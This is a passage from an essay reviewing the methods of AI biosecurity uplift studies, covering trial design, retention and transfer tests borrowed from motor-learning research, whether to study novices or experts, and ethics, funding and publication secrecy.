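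The design can show that a new model helps more than the last one, but not how much either helps compared with a search engine, which is the comparison that matters most for misuse. Small gains also add up. If each of five successive models made people 1.2 times as fast as the one before, no single comparison would show a large gain, but the last model would make them about 2.5 times as fast as the starting point. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

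One trial's result also predicts the next trial's less well than its confidence interval suggests. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, another LessWrong post, reanalyzes METR's first developer study on the assumption that the effects of AI vary between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. If so, a repeat could plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI. Paskov and colleagues likewise advise policymakers to rely on several studies with different designs that reach the same conclusion.

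### What motor learning research would add

Several practices that are routine in research on physical skill are rare in uplift studies. The table compares the usual practices in skill research with those of the two hands-on trials that have published their methods.

| Practice | Hong and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retention test after a delay, without AI | No | No |
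| Transfer test on a new task | No | No |
| Repeated attempts | Unlimited | Two |
| Group that learns only from demonstrations | No | No |
| Predicted chance of success before trying | No | No |

Hong and colleagues stopped collecting data on the last day of the trial, when the AI group still had its chatbots. This design suits studies of misuse better than studies of technician training. Bringing participants back for one session a month later would add little time to an eight-week laboratory trial. Some would not return, as happened with about a third of participants in the stadium tourniquet trial, and the most motivated might be the most likely to come back.

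Transfer also matters for misuse, because trials don't use the tasks people fear. Hong and colleagues estimated the effect of AI on a hypothetical new task, using a statistical model of the five tasks that participants had attempted. A transfer test would check such an estimate by giving participants a task they had not seen. If the AI group did no better on it than the internet group, its lead on the earlier tasks probably came from being told the answers.

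The Hong trial goes further than most motor learning experiments in studying repeated attempts. The researchers recorded how many attempts people made and when they first succeeded. They did not time the same task again after success, which would help to distinguish an early head start from faster learning.

Of the comparison groups that uplift studies lack, one that learns from video alone might change the interpretation most. Participants in both groups of the Hong trial could watch YouTube and rated it their most helpful resource. An exploratory analysis found no sign that the effect of AI on cell culture depended on how much people searched YouTube, but the trial was too small for this to be strong evidence. No uplift study has randomly given some novices a good set of video demonstrations and others a chatbot. If the two groups did equally well, the chatbot would be adding little beyond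 what videos already offer.

Confidence ratings are the easiest measure to add. The *LLM Novice Uplift* study collected them every half hour, but on written questions. Hong and colleagues asked participants about effort, frustration and their own performance, and whether AI was helping. These opinions about work in progress can't be compared with a result the way a prediction like "I have a 40% chance of finishing this" can.

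Romero-Severson and colleagues advise researchers to record what participants do and avoid inferring what they think or feel. Asking participants to state a probability follows that advice, because the researcher only records the number they give.

Uplift studies could take their measures from motor learning research, but they would need larger samples than that field often uses. A retention test with 19 people in each group would give results as unreliable as many of those in motor learning journals. Each added outcome also gives researchers another chance to find a difference by luck, so they would need to name the primary outcome in advance.

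### Novices or experts

Critics of the Hong trial argue that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they will get useful help from a model well before beginners do. On this view, a company that waits for uplift among novices will have already released models that help more capable people. The critics add that past attackers were not beginners. Members of Aum Shinrikyo had graduate degrees in science, and a senior biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

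The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 people with biology doctorates would contain 0.2 on average. This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to cause mass harm, and it leaves out each person's chance of success. If experts were 2,000 times as likely to succeed, they would pose the larger total risk.

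Researchers also started with novices for practical reasons. Novices are easy to find and differ little in relevant experience. Among experts, one may be three years past a doctorate while another has run a laboratory for twenty years. If a small trial put them in opposite groups, the difference in results would mostly reflect their experience. Experts' time is also expensive. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one researcher who had studied law students because practicing lawyers cost too much.

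A crossover design accounts for differences between experts by comparing each person with herself. Each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half start with AI. The ten people who answered the written questions in the *LLM Novice Uplift* study alternated in much the same way. The design is harder to use for manual work, because people carry what they learn from the first task into the second, and two laboratory tasks are seldom equally difficult.

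Studies of experts have the opposite problem with base rates, because experts can already do standard procedures. A task that could detect uplift among them would have to be difficult or new, and the more it resembles worrying work, the harder the study is to justify. Righetti says that research of this kind demands more oversight than his own trial did.

The two sides want answers to different questions. Novice trials estimate how many more people could do basic laboratory work, while expert trials would give earlier warning that models had started to matter. Hands-on evidence exists only for novices, most of them undergraduates. People with a biology degree and a particular gap in their training fall between novices and experts. If Chan and colleagues are right that some university training helps people get more from AI, a null result among novices is least reassuring about this group.

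### Ethics and publication

A trial of dangerous skills could teach participants those skills, and its results could help someone misuse them. To address the first risk, Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials and chose tasks whose products did not combine into anything harmful. An ethics board approved the protocol. To address the second, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication.

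Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up. According to the paper, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main outcome before the trial began, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result. Even so, companies with an interest in the result helped pay for the trial.

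Romero-Severson and colleagues also went through a human-subjects review, and they recommend that others do the same even where the law doesn't require it. They caution that pay could stand in for an attacker's motivation but could also attract people who care only about the money, and that it should never be high enough to pressure anyone into taking part. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol.

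Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews, nine were public and four were under review. Researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Even published studies can leave out basic details of their design. One interviewee complained that readers of a company's model report often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail.

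In biosecurity, published studies may make AI look less helpful to novices than it is. Reviewers have the most reason to hold back the studies that find the largest effects, and companies have little commercial reason to publicize them. Motor learning research probably has the opposite bias, because null results go unpublished. Outsiders can't check whether biosecurity research is biased in this way without seeing the unpublished studies.

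Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which the public gets enough detail to interpret a result and vetted people get the rest. An outside advisory board could decide what belongs in each version. Before starting a study, some researchers also negotiate a contractual right to publish, though those who depend on a company for access to its models are in a weak position to insist on one.
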